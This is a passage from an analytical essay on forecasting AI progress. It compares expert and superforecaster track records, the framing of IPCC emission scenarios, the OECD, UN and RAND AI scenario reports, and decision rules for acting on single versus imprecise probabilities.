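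One of the panel's questions concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by three dates:

| Expert forecasts | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
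| 75th percentile | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| 90th percentile | 45% | 65% | 95% |

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The answer is yes, in the ordinary sense of the words, 14 years before the last deadline.

The formal answer depends on the Clay Institute, and validation could take several years. The question requires a credible report from the institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial AI help. In the second case, a majority of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without AI. According to MathWorld, the institute will not consider a solution for the prize until two years after publication. The question requires only a report, not a prize, but the 2027 version could still resolve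 as "no" if the institute is cautious.

The quarter of experts who gave at least an 81% chance of a solution by 2040 look far better than those who gave 30% or less. But nine in ten experts gave no more than about a 45% chance of a solution by 2027, so at least three in five of that top quarter must also have thought a solution by then was less likely than not.

The written reasons are more useful than the ranking. Experts with high forecasts most often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. That problem was solved, but by OpenAI. Some experts with low forecasts argued that current language models could not produce deep new ideas. Others thought AI might succeed but expected the prize rules to delay recognition. Two experts could therefore both have given 3% for 2027, one because they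 doubted AI's ability and the other because they expected a delay. The September proof would be strong evidence against the first expert's view of AI and almost none against the second's.

### When argument does not settle a disagreement

Experts who disagree because they know different facts should move closer together once they share those facts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade one another about the chances of catastrophe, including from AI, but the two groups remained far apart.

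This suggests that missing information was not the main cause. The participants may have held different models, or begun with different assumptions about how often predictions of radical change come true. They may also have had little reason to concede, since it will be decades before anyone scores a forecast for 2100. Sarma and colleagues report the same pattern outside the tournament, where people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

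Short-term results have not settled the argument either. Murphy and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the specialists had expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but both groups had significantly underestimated progress by 2025. This is a reason to doubt both groups' models.

People may change their views slowly in response to events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where each step represents a much bigger historical change than the one before. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% moved by no more than one step. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These small movements could mean that the year's progress fitted most people's models, or that people interpreted it through models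 they had no intention of giving up.

### Which groups have forecast best

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

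Some of the errors were large. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2030, but AI scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, also on the panel, had given a 7% chance to a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Inferring the economic effects directly from the test scores would have produced worse forecasts, which is a good reason to ask about capability and adoption separately.

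The ranking is a weak basis for weighting the groups in a long-range forecast. Several of the misses share a cause, the faster progress that began in 2024, so they are closer to one error than to several independent ones. The company leaders mostly made loose public statements rather than answering the panel's questions. Their error also looks small only over short periods. If the same proportional delay applied, an event they forecast in two years would take between two and six.

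Experts and superforecasters were also statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the panel's forecasts about AI progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters had become more optimistic than experts on some questions. For example, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Since most of the disagreement is within groups, giving one group more weight would leave most of it in place.

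Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests a better way to use track records. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend. If he had published a forecast for each trend and a weight for each, readers could have used the next few results to decide which forecast to keep.

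### What a survey would have to ask

A survey can ask for the same information. It could name a disputed mechanism, such as AI research automation causing a lasting acceleration, and ask each respondent how likely it is. It would then ask for the chance of the milestone if the mechanism operates and if it does not. The three answers determine the overall forecast:

P(milestone) = P(mechanism) × P(milestone | mechanism) + P(no mechanism) × P(milestone | no mechanism)

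Here are three hypothetical respondents, forecasting a milestone by 2035:

| | Chance of mechanism | Milestone if it operates | Milestone if not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| Carla | 80% | 40% | 20% | 36% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about whether the mechanism will operate, but an ordinary survey would show Ben and Carla in agreement and Ana as the outlier. Proof that the mechanism operates would raise Ben's forecast from 36% to 90% but Carla's only to 40%, because Carla expects other obstacles to matter more.

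The Forecasting Research Institute has asked some of these questions. It designed the survey behind *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* to elicit forecasts about AI speeding up its own development, and in 2026 it asked which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040. To recover respondents' models, analysts would have to link each respondent's answers to that person's timeline and publish the combinations, because separate medians for each question would not show which answers were held together.

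Survey designers also need to ask for the quantity that the report will quote. The panel asked experts what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues present as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, argued that it had probably misreported the result. An expert who felt sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

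More detailed questions will not help respondents who have no model to report, and their answers may depend on wording as much as the 2023 dates did. Researchers could test this by giving random halves of the sample the same conditional questions in different forms. They could also ask each person separately for the overall probability and see whether it matches the one the formula gives.

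## Scenarios without probabilities: emission pathways and official AI assessments

Respondents to a survey built around a disputed mechanism still have to estimate how likely that mechanism is. Climate assessors project warming under several emission pathways without estimating how likely each pathway is. Official AI assessments also describe several futures without probabilities, but mostly for a different reason.

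### Why emission pathways have no probabilities

AR6's best estimate of warming by the end of this century is 1.8°C under a low-emission pathway and 4.4°C under a very high one. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs both figures, because the gap between them shows roughly what is at stake. Their average, 3.1°C, describes neither pathway. Weighting the pathways by probability would also require predicting what governments will do, including those that commissioned the assessment. A confident prediction that emissions will fall could even persuade some governments that they need not act, and so turn out to be wrong.

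How well this argument works depends on the reader. An engineer designing a sea wall in Rotterdam has almost no influence over global emissions, so to the engineer they are one more unknown, like the ice sheets, and a probability would help. Besides policy, the pathways also differ in their assumptions about population growth and the cost of solar panels, which no government simply chooses.

### The dispute over the 2000 scenarios

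The IPCC commissioned forty emission scenarios from modelling teams for a special report in 2000, as Nappo recounts in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026). None assumed new climate policies. The IPCC assigned the scenarios no probabilities and asked readers to treat all forty as equally sound. The following year, its third assessment used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

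Stephen Schneider, who had helped write the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that readers could not tell whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one. He expected them to supply their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the people who had built the scenarios.

The readers' guesses could differ widely. Someone who spread probability evenly over the published range would put the chance of more than 5°C at 18%. Someone who thought the middle most likely, with probability falling in a straight line to zero at each end, would put it at 7%. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon supplied their own probabilities in *Science*, as Schneider had predicted. They treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C.

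Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that nobody can measure how often societies take a particular path. A scenario shows what follows if people make certain choices. Experts who attached probabilities to those choices would be presenting opinion as knowledge, and readers might ignore futures that deserved attention.

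Their point about repeated measurements would also rule out probabilities for climate sensitivity, which the IPCC gives even though nobody can measure how often a planet has a given sensitivity. The argument from choice is stronger, and later events partly supported their caution about expert opinion. In the early 2000s, emissions grew faster than in even the most fossil-heavy IPCC scenario, but growth slowed sharply in the 2010s. Experts who had assigned probabilities in 2007 might well have put too much weight on the highest scenarios.

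### The highest pathway as "business as usual"

The later dispute was about RCP8.5, the highest of AR5's four pathways, and its successor in AR6. RCP8.5 described a world without climate policy. Many studies called it "business as usual", although other scenarios without climate policy had much lower emissions.

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to label RCP8.5 "business as usual". The pathway assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100, and they expected about 3°C of warming under existing policies. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year, finding that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1% of it. Both claims can be true, because the pathways had not moved far apart by 2020, so a match up to then is little evidence of what coal use will be in 2100.

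AR6 still gave the pathways no probabilities, but its physical science volume noted that researchers thought emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 were unlikely, given recent changes in the energy sector. The scientists designing pathways for the next generation of climate models went further and called such emissions implausible.

Schneider was right that readers would supply the missing probabilities themselves. Many treated the most extreme pathway as the default until a public dispute corrected them. Correcting them took a judgement that this pathway needed an improbable amount of coal, not a probability for every pathway. Coal use depends on geology and prices as well as policy, so assessors can rule out or downgrade a pathway on such grounds without predicting what their readers will decide.

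### How the IPCC collects scenarios now

The IPCC no longer commissions emission scenarios. At a workshop in 2005, participants objected that the IPCC had a conflict of interest if it both created and assessed scenarios. Its working group on mitigation now invites research teams to submit their own. For AR6 they submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed a check for basic information and consistency with past data.

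The mitigation group sets no limit on how many scenarios one model can contribute. About two dozen models supplied the 1,700 scenarios, and some supplied many more than others. Nappo concludes that the average scenario in the collection, and the range that holds the middle half, have "no probabilistic significance whatsoever".

As with climate models that share code, the approach with the most entries pulls the average towards itself without being any more likely. This problem comes from how the IPCC collects scenarios, not from human choice. An average of every AI timeline on the internet would have the same problem, because the most prolific forecasters would count most.

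The collection can still show what is feasible. Emissions peak no later than 2025 in every AR6 scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C. Many teams had looked for ways to reach that target, including ways that delayed action, so the lack of scenarios with a later peak is evidence that delay makes the target very hard to reach. The same scenarios differ widely in their mix of energy sources, which suggests that governments have more freedom in choosing that mix. The AR6 summary states that emissions "are projected to peak" before 2025 in these scenarios, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a forecast.

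The IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios in order to stay neutral between policies. Nappo argues that, as a result, the scenarios modelling teams submit cover some possible futures thinly and seldom trace global pathways down to particular countries. Nappo leans towards reform. One proposal is a "structured ensemble", in which someone decides in advance which questions the scenarios should cover. Whoever decided that would gain influence over the assessment, but modelling teams already have that influence under the present rules because they choose which futures to explore.

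### Four paths for AI to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from representatives of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress to 2030 could plateau, slow down, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically.

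The detailed versions of these four futures come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

| | AI in 2030 | Main causes | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Scaling reaches its limits, or investment falls | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
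| Progress slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks of hours or days | Existing methods only partly fix AI's weaknesses; chips, data and energy run short | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs and better algorithms | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Major breakthroughs, and AI that helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

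Each scenario also has two variants. In one variant of continued progress, for example, AI remains poor at forming memories.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they found too little evidence to discount any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had low confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. The IPCC faced similar uncertainty about sea level, because it did not know whether tall ice cliffs would collapse. Emission pathways are left unweighted for a different reason, which is that they depend on policy choices, whereas no government can choose whether larger training runs will keep producing better AI.

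Presenting four scenarios in a row, with equal space for each, invites the kind of guess that worried Schneider. Readers might give each one a 25% probability, or settle on one of the middle two because they look moderate. Like the sea-level probability box, the format also responds poorly to new evidence. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their first scenario AI stays roughly as capable as it was then. Bengio and colleagues reported a score of about 25% for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the set of hard maths problems. By July 2026 the best score was 88%. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than the scenario describes.

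Some of the uncertainty behind the scenarios is quantified. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, though studies cannot rule out factors from two to six. Over four years, that range compounds to savings of between 16 and about 1,300 times. Their own figure for 2030, if progress continues at the upper end of the estimates, is only 10 to 100 times, which fits a yearly factor of two or three better than six. They have much less evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development, which is a large part of the difference between scenarios where progress continues and those where it accelerates.

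### The UN panel's first report

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body that looks more like the IPCC, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its 40 members serve as individuals, and its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, three months after its members first met.

The panel does not grade the evidence or agreement behind its findings on a fixed scale, though it sometimes describes evidence as "mixed" or "thin". It also does not record who disagreed about what. A disclaimer states that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all 40 members accepted a given sentence or a sizeable minority objected to it.

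The absence of grades matters most in the panel's account of where AI is heading. The panel outlines one sequence of developments and gives no dates. In the short term, it expects larger models and early AI agents to handle real-world tasks. In the medium term, AI would learn to reason about causes, and networks of agents would work together. In the long term, the panel expects "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration.

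Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had included both acceleration and a plateau among four possibilities. Yoshua Bengio chaired that assessment and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel mentions that shortages of energy and good data could hold back progress, but it does not include a plateau among its futures. It also does not list the pace of AI progress among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, although it says the list gives only examples.

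The panel handles disagreement better on economics. It cites forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also cites a survey in which economists, AI researchers and others made separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, and just under 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same speed of progress, so they differed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI. A single average of their forecasts would not have shown this.

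Three months gave the panel little time to develop a grading system, but it may still adopt one. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

### RAND's three archetypes

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe the people who disagree instead of the futures they expect. They sort expert opinion into three archetypes:

| | What AGI requires | When AGI arrives | Effect on the economy |
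|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computation, with small improvements to current methods | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Fast |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Significant new methods, and perhaps a replacement for current ones | Mid-2030s to after 2050 | Uncertain |
| Economic sceptics | No shared view | No shared view | Slow, with transformation in the 2040s or later |

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is their example of a scaling maximalist. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, represents the second group and argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no internal model of the world and cannot plan.

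A forecaster could not turn this table into a mixture by weighting each archetype, because the accounts in a mixture must exclude one another, and an economic sceptic can agree with Amodei about when AGI will arrive. The archetypes also come from a reading of the literature, and nobody counted how many experts hold each view. Language models drafted summaries of most of that literature for the human researchers to check and revise.

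The three points of dispute that Sarma and colleagues identify are more useful for forecasting:

- **Capability:** whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI.
- **Diffusion:** how quickly AGI would change the economy once it exists.
- **Takeoff:** how fast AI would keep improving after it reaches human level. It might improve gradually, improve very rapidly by automating AI research, or run into lasting bottlenecks.

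The first two questions have two possible positions each and the last has three, which makes twelve combinations. These do exclude one another, so a forecaster could assign each a probability. An economic sceptic and a scaling maximalist might then find that they disagree only about diffusion.

Each question also needs different evidence. For capability, Sarma and colleagues would look at how well models costing $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. For takeoff, they would track the share of AI research that AI does, though they warn that companies hold the best data, as METR found at Anthropic. They think diffusion may be the hardest to settle in advance, because slow economic effects today fit both lasting barriers and the early stage of a large change.

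The review mostly assumes that investment and scaling will continue. It does not develop the case in which they stop, so it has no counterpart to the OECD's first scenario.

### Choices and mechanisms

The climate argument for leaving out probabilities applies only to questions about what people will do, such as whether governments will slow AI development, and even then mainly when the reader is one of the people deciding. It does not apply to questions about how AI works, such as whether larger models will be enough for AGI.

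| Set of scenarios | What differs between them | Does the climate argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC emission pathways | Policy, with some economics and technology | Largely |
| OECD paths to 2030 | How AI works, with some investment decisions | Hardly |
| RAND archetypes | How AI works and how economies absorb it | Hardly |
| AI development with or without a deliberate slowdown | Policy | Yes |

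Several AI scenarios combine assumptions about the technology with assumptions about what people do. In the OECD's scenario where AI progress stalls, the cause could be that scaling stops working or that investors withdraw. In the "Take-Off" scenario of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and competition leads developers to neglect safety. A minister who reads it cannot tell how much of the danger comes from the technology and how much from the race between developers, which governments could try to restrain. Separate versions with and without a race, at the same level of AI ability, would show how much danger the race adds.

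The AI Futures Project gives probabilities only for AI development without a deliberate slowdown. Climate assessors do much the same when they fix an emission pathway and then give a "likely" range for the warming.

A hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 55% chance by 2035 if development goes ahead at full speed and a 25% chance if governments slow it. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 46%. The American government could help bring about a slowdown, so it needs the two separate estimates to see how much its decision might change the probability. The overall figure is less useful for this because it already includes a guess about that decision.

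Most governments are more like the engineer in Rotterdam. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A country with almost none can prepare for a slowdown but cannot cause one. To plan its schools or its power grid, it needs to know how likely a slowdown is, and a forecast conditional on full speed omits that probability.

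## Whether a single probability is enough for decisions

Planners who can't influence AI development can't wait for forecasters to agree on a model. Decision theorists disagree about whether these planners should act on a single probability, calculated by weighting the models' forecasts, or on a range of probabilities.

### The case for one distribution

Under Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate this, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which requires a single probability for each outcome.

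Suppose that Models A and B, the hypothetical models used earlier, forecast AI that can do most programming. A university is considering whether to rewrite a programming course in preparation. The work costs 1 unit of staff time and saves 4 units if the AI arrives by 2030. If p is the probability of arrival, then

expected gain = 4p − 1

and rewriting is worthwhile when p is above 25%. Model A's 80% gives an expected gain of 2.2, and Model B's 5% gives a loss of 0.8. With equal weights, these average to a gain of 0.7, exactly what the combined probability of 42.5% gives. If the university decides only once and expects no further evidence, the two separate curves add nothing to the mixture. Doubt about the model is one more thing the university doesn't know, and the weights already account for it.

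The university will either rewrite the course or leave it alone, even if the dean refuses to choose weights for the models. Rewriting makes sense only if Model A deserves a weight above about 27%, so either way the dean will be acting as if the weight were above or below that figure. If the dean doesn't state the weight, colleagues can't challenge it. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers without firm probabilities to do their best with the numbers: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

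A single probability also lets others score the forecaster later. Under a common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty under this rule by reporting what they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.28 for 80%.

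No fixed rule does the same for ranges. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a rule under which honest reporting is never worse than lying must give every forecast the same score. In their solution, the person who will use the forecast announces in advance the chances of using various weighted averages of the range. After seeing the report, that person draws one average at random, acts on it, and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. This could work for a consultant with one client, but an AI timeline has thousands of readers facing different decisions. A forecaster who publishes Models A and B separately largely avoids the problem, since others can score each model by the ordinary rule.

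### The chance that the argument is wrong

Weights that sum to 1 leave no room for a model that nobody has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of an event X given that the argument A behind the calculation is sound. The probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk, for this reader, comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

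One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. They also discuss the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but the experts had missed the flaw.

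Ord and colleagues separate three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may be a poor application of the theory, or the calculation may contain a mistake. All three could affect an AI timeline. If a forecaster assigns a 90% probability to the theory that more computation produces more capable AI, 70% to the model being sound if that theory holds, and 95% to the code being correct, the chance that all three are sound is only about 60%.

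A small chance of error hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and it is often unclear whether correcting for it should raise or lower the forecast. The correction matters most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. In the earlier example, the AI Futures Model puts the chance of the speedup that METR estimated at 4%, and giving a rival model 10% of the weight nearly doubles that chance to 7.6%.

A Bayesian can accept all of this, since the formula is a mixture and produces one number. But it requires a value for P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that value should be. If there is a 20% chance that both Model A and Model B are wrong, and nobody can say how likely the event would then be, the 42.5% estimate becomes a range from 34% to 54%. Cotra faced this problem with "none of these" and assumed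 that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk shows how much an overlooked assumption can matter. It adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to catastrophe but ignores timing. In the adapted model, each step takes time, so researchers might learn to make AI safe before a catastrophe, or a different disaster might happen first. When both models used probabilities from the same survey, the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% in the original and 6.7% in the adapted version, about a third lower. Some of this reduction reflected a greater chance of other disasters, such as nuclear war, rather than of good outcomes.

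The new figure isn't necessarily better. The entrant's assumption that researchers would solve the safety problem completely and all at once is doubtful, and a model with several separate routes to catastrophe could give a higher risk than Carlsmith's. But analysts who only refined the six probabilities would not have found the assumption about timing, and they could not have weighted a model they had not imagined.

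### Leaving "model-land"

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" for the imaginary world in which all of a model's assumptions hold. The share of simulations in which an event happens is a probability in that world, and treating it as a real-world probability means assuming that the model's structure is perfect.

They doubt that weighting several models solves the problem. Statisticians know how to spread probability over the possible values of an unknown parameter. But a model's structure is a mathematical function, and it isn't clear how to spread probability over all the functions that might describe the world, or why averaging a few imperfect ones should give the right distribution. In some systems, a slightly wrong structure eventually produces badly wrong forecasts, even from perfect starting data.

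How forecasters can leave model-land depends on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, they use the same model many times and can check its forecasts against what happened. In "climate-like" tasks, the model is out of use long before the outcome is known, so they must rely on expert judgement about how far to trust it and be open about its limits. Thompson and Smith approve of AR5's decision to give the models' 90% range for warming only about a two-thirds chance of containing the actual warming.

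An AI arrival date is climate-like, but some intermediate quantities, such as benchmark scores and the speed of AI research, are more weather-like. Forecasters can therefore test parts of a model long before the milestone arrives, as the METR assessment did. Thompson and Smith also suggest testing a team's attitude by asking whether, with a hundred times the resources, it would refine its current probabilities or build a better model. The AI Futures Project has rebuilt or extended its model twice since April 2025, which suggests its members would build a better one.

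Bayesians can rightly reply that AR5's discount is itself a weight, since someone had to judge the chance that the models were wrong. Thompson and Smith do not object to probabilities based on judgement. But a full distribution would also have needed separate probabilities for warming above and below the models' range, with little evidence for either.

### Letting the stakes set the range

If forecasters can't defend one probability, they can use a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the appeal with a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to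 be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Bayesians regard this pattern as a mistake, while supporters of imprecise probability regard it as reasonable caution.

People need a rule for acting on a set of probabilities. Averaging them into one gives the Bayesian answer again and loses the caution. Another rule, maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. This can be far too cautious if the set contains every probability that the evidence allows.

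Bradley and colleagues take a middle position, using Hill's earlier decision model. In this model, a person holds several nested sets of probabilities. The narrowest contains the best estimates, and each wider set deserves more confidence because it rules out less. The stakes determine how much confidence a decision requires, and so which set to use. Someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella can use a narrow set, but someone approving a nuclear plant near a town needs a wider one. The decision-maker, rather than the scientist, makes the value judgement about how much caution the stakes call for.

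Consider the university again. It could rewrite one course, or it could convert its whole computing faculty at a thousand times the cost and with a thousand times the possible saving. It holds three sets of weights on Model A:

| Confidence | Weight on Model A | Arrival by 2030 | Expected gain, one course | Expected gain, whole faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40–60% | 35–50% | 0.4 to 1 | 400 to 1,000 |
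| Medium | 20–80% | 20–65% | −0.2 to 1.6 | −200 to 1,600 |
| High | 0–100% | 5–80% | −0.8 to 2.2 | −800 to 2,200 |

For the single course, the university uses the narrow set. Even the lowest expected value is a gain of 0.4, so it rewrites the course. For converting the faculty, it uses the widest set, which runs from one model's figure to the other's, like a probability box. The lowest expected value is a loss of 800, so under maximin the university leaves the faculty as it is. A Bayesian using 42.5% would rewrite the course and convert the faculty, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand can't turn an expected gain into an expected loss.

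The result depends on the rule as well as the set. Bradley and colleagues also mention a less cautious rule, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. Under that rule, the university would convert the faculty unless it put more than 73% of the weight on the lowest value.

Caution can also favour acting. Suppose the university could instead buy insurance for 1,000, and would lose 4,000 without it if the AI arrived by 2030. At any single probability, buying has the same advantage as converting the faculty, 4,000p − 1,000. But doing nothing could now have an expected loss of up to 3,200, so under maximin the university buys the insurance. Bayesians find it odd that maximin treats two decisions with identical advantages differently. A defender of maximin could answer that the insured university knows its costs whichever model is right. In AI policy, both acting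 and waiting usually have uncertain consequences, so the cautious choice may not be obvious.

Bradley and colleagues recommend that the IPCC report the same finding at more than one level of confidence where it can. In an illustration based on AR5, they give the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C as at most 10% with medium confidence and at most 20% with high confidence. If assessors publish only one of these estimates, they imply how cautious readers should be. Policymakers could instead tell assessors beforehand how much confidence their decisions require.

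With this approach, assessors only need to rank the sets by confidence, which is less demanding than assigning exact weights. But they still have to choose the sets' boundaries, and a Bayesian may ask why 40% and 60% are easier to defend than 50%. Different teams may also mean different things by "high confidence", and Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common scale for it. In *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (2018), Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed a clearer link between the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales. A published comment recommended against adopting it, and the three replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025).

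### Paralysis, inconsistency and learning

If one option looks better under some probabilities and worse under others, a person who holds a range of probabilities may have no reason to prefer either. Critics call this paralysis. Supporters of ranges answer that the person does lack a reason, and that forcing a precise probability would only hide that. In practice, a rule such as maximin always yields a choice, though it may be a poor one.

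The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more serious problem in 2010. Someone knows nothing about how a coin is biased and is about to receive two offers, one after the other:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Lose 10 | Win 15 |
| Bet 2 | Win 15 | Lose 10 |
| Both bets | Win 5 | Win 5 |

Each bet alone has an expected value between −10 and 15, so someone applying maximin to one bet at a time would refuse both and give up a certain gain of 5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, because the two expected values always add up to 5. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities.

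Critics of Elga's argument pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. Others think that refusing both can be permissible. In practice, policymakers can guard against refusing both by judging related choices together. A government that judges them separately might reject one programme that helps only if AI arrives early and another that helps only if it arrives late, even though the two together would be worth having in either case. This approach fails if different departments decide separately or the second option comes as a surprise.

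Wide ranges can also make people insensitive to evidence. In an earlier example, Model A gave a 90% chance that AI would pass a certain test and Model B gave 10%. After a pass, the university's three sets change as follows:

| Weight on A before the test | Weight on A after a pass | Arrival by 2030 after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 86–93% | 69–75% |
| 20–80% | 69–97% | 57–78% |
| 0–100% | 0–100% | 5–80% |

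The test doesn't change the widest set, because no result can change the mind of someone who was certain of either model. The university would therefore still refuse to convert its faculty, even though a pass is strong evidence for Model A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. One response is to exclude the most extreme opinions, which would at least let evidence change the set. For a high-stakes decision about AI, the set should be wide enough to include serious doubts but not so wide that no evidence could settle them.

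Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has a true statement on its heads side and the denial of that statement on its tails side. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. The coin then lands showing a statement the observer knows nothing about. It has landed heads if that statement is true, so the observer's chance of heads now runs from 0 to 100%. This is awkward because, with precise probabilities, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Defenders of ranges reply that the observer has learned that the coin's result depends on whether the statement is true, so ignorance about the statement should carry over to the coin.

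### Whether the probabilities should inform policy at all

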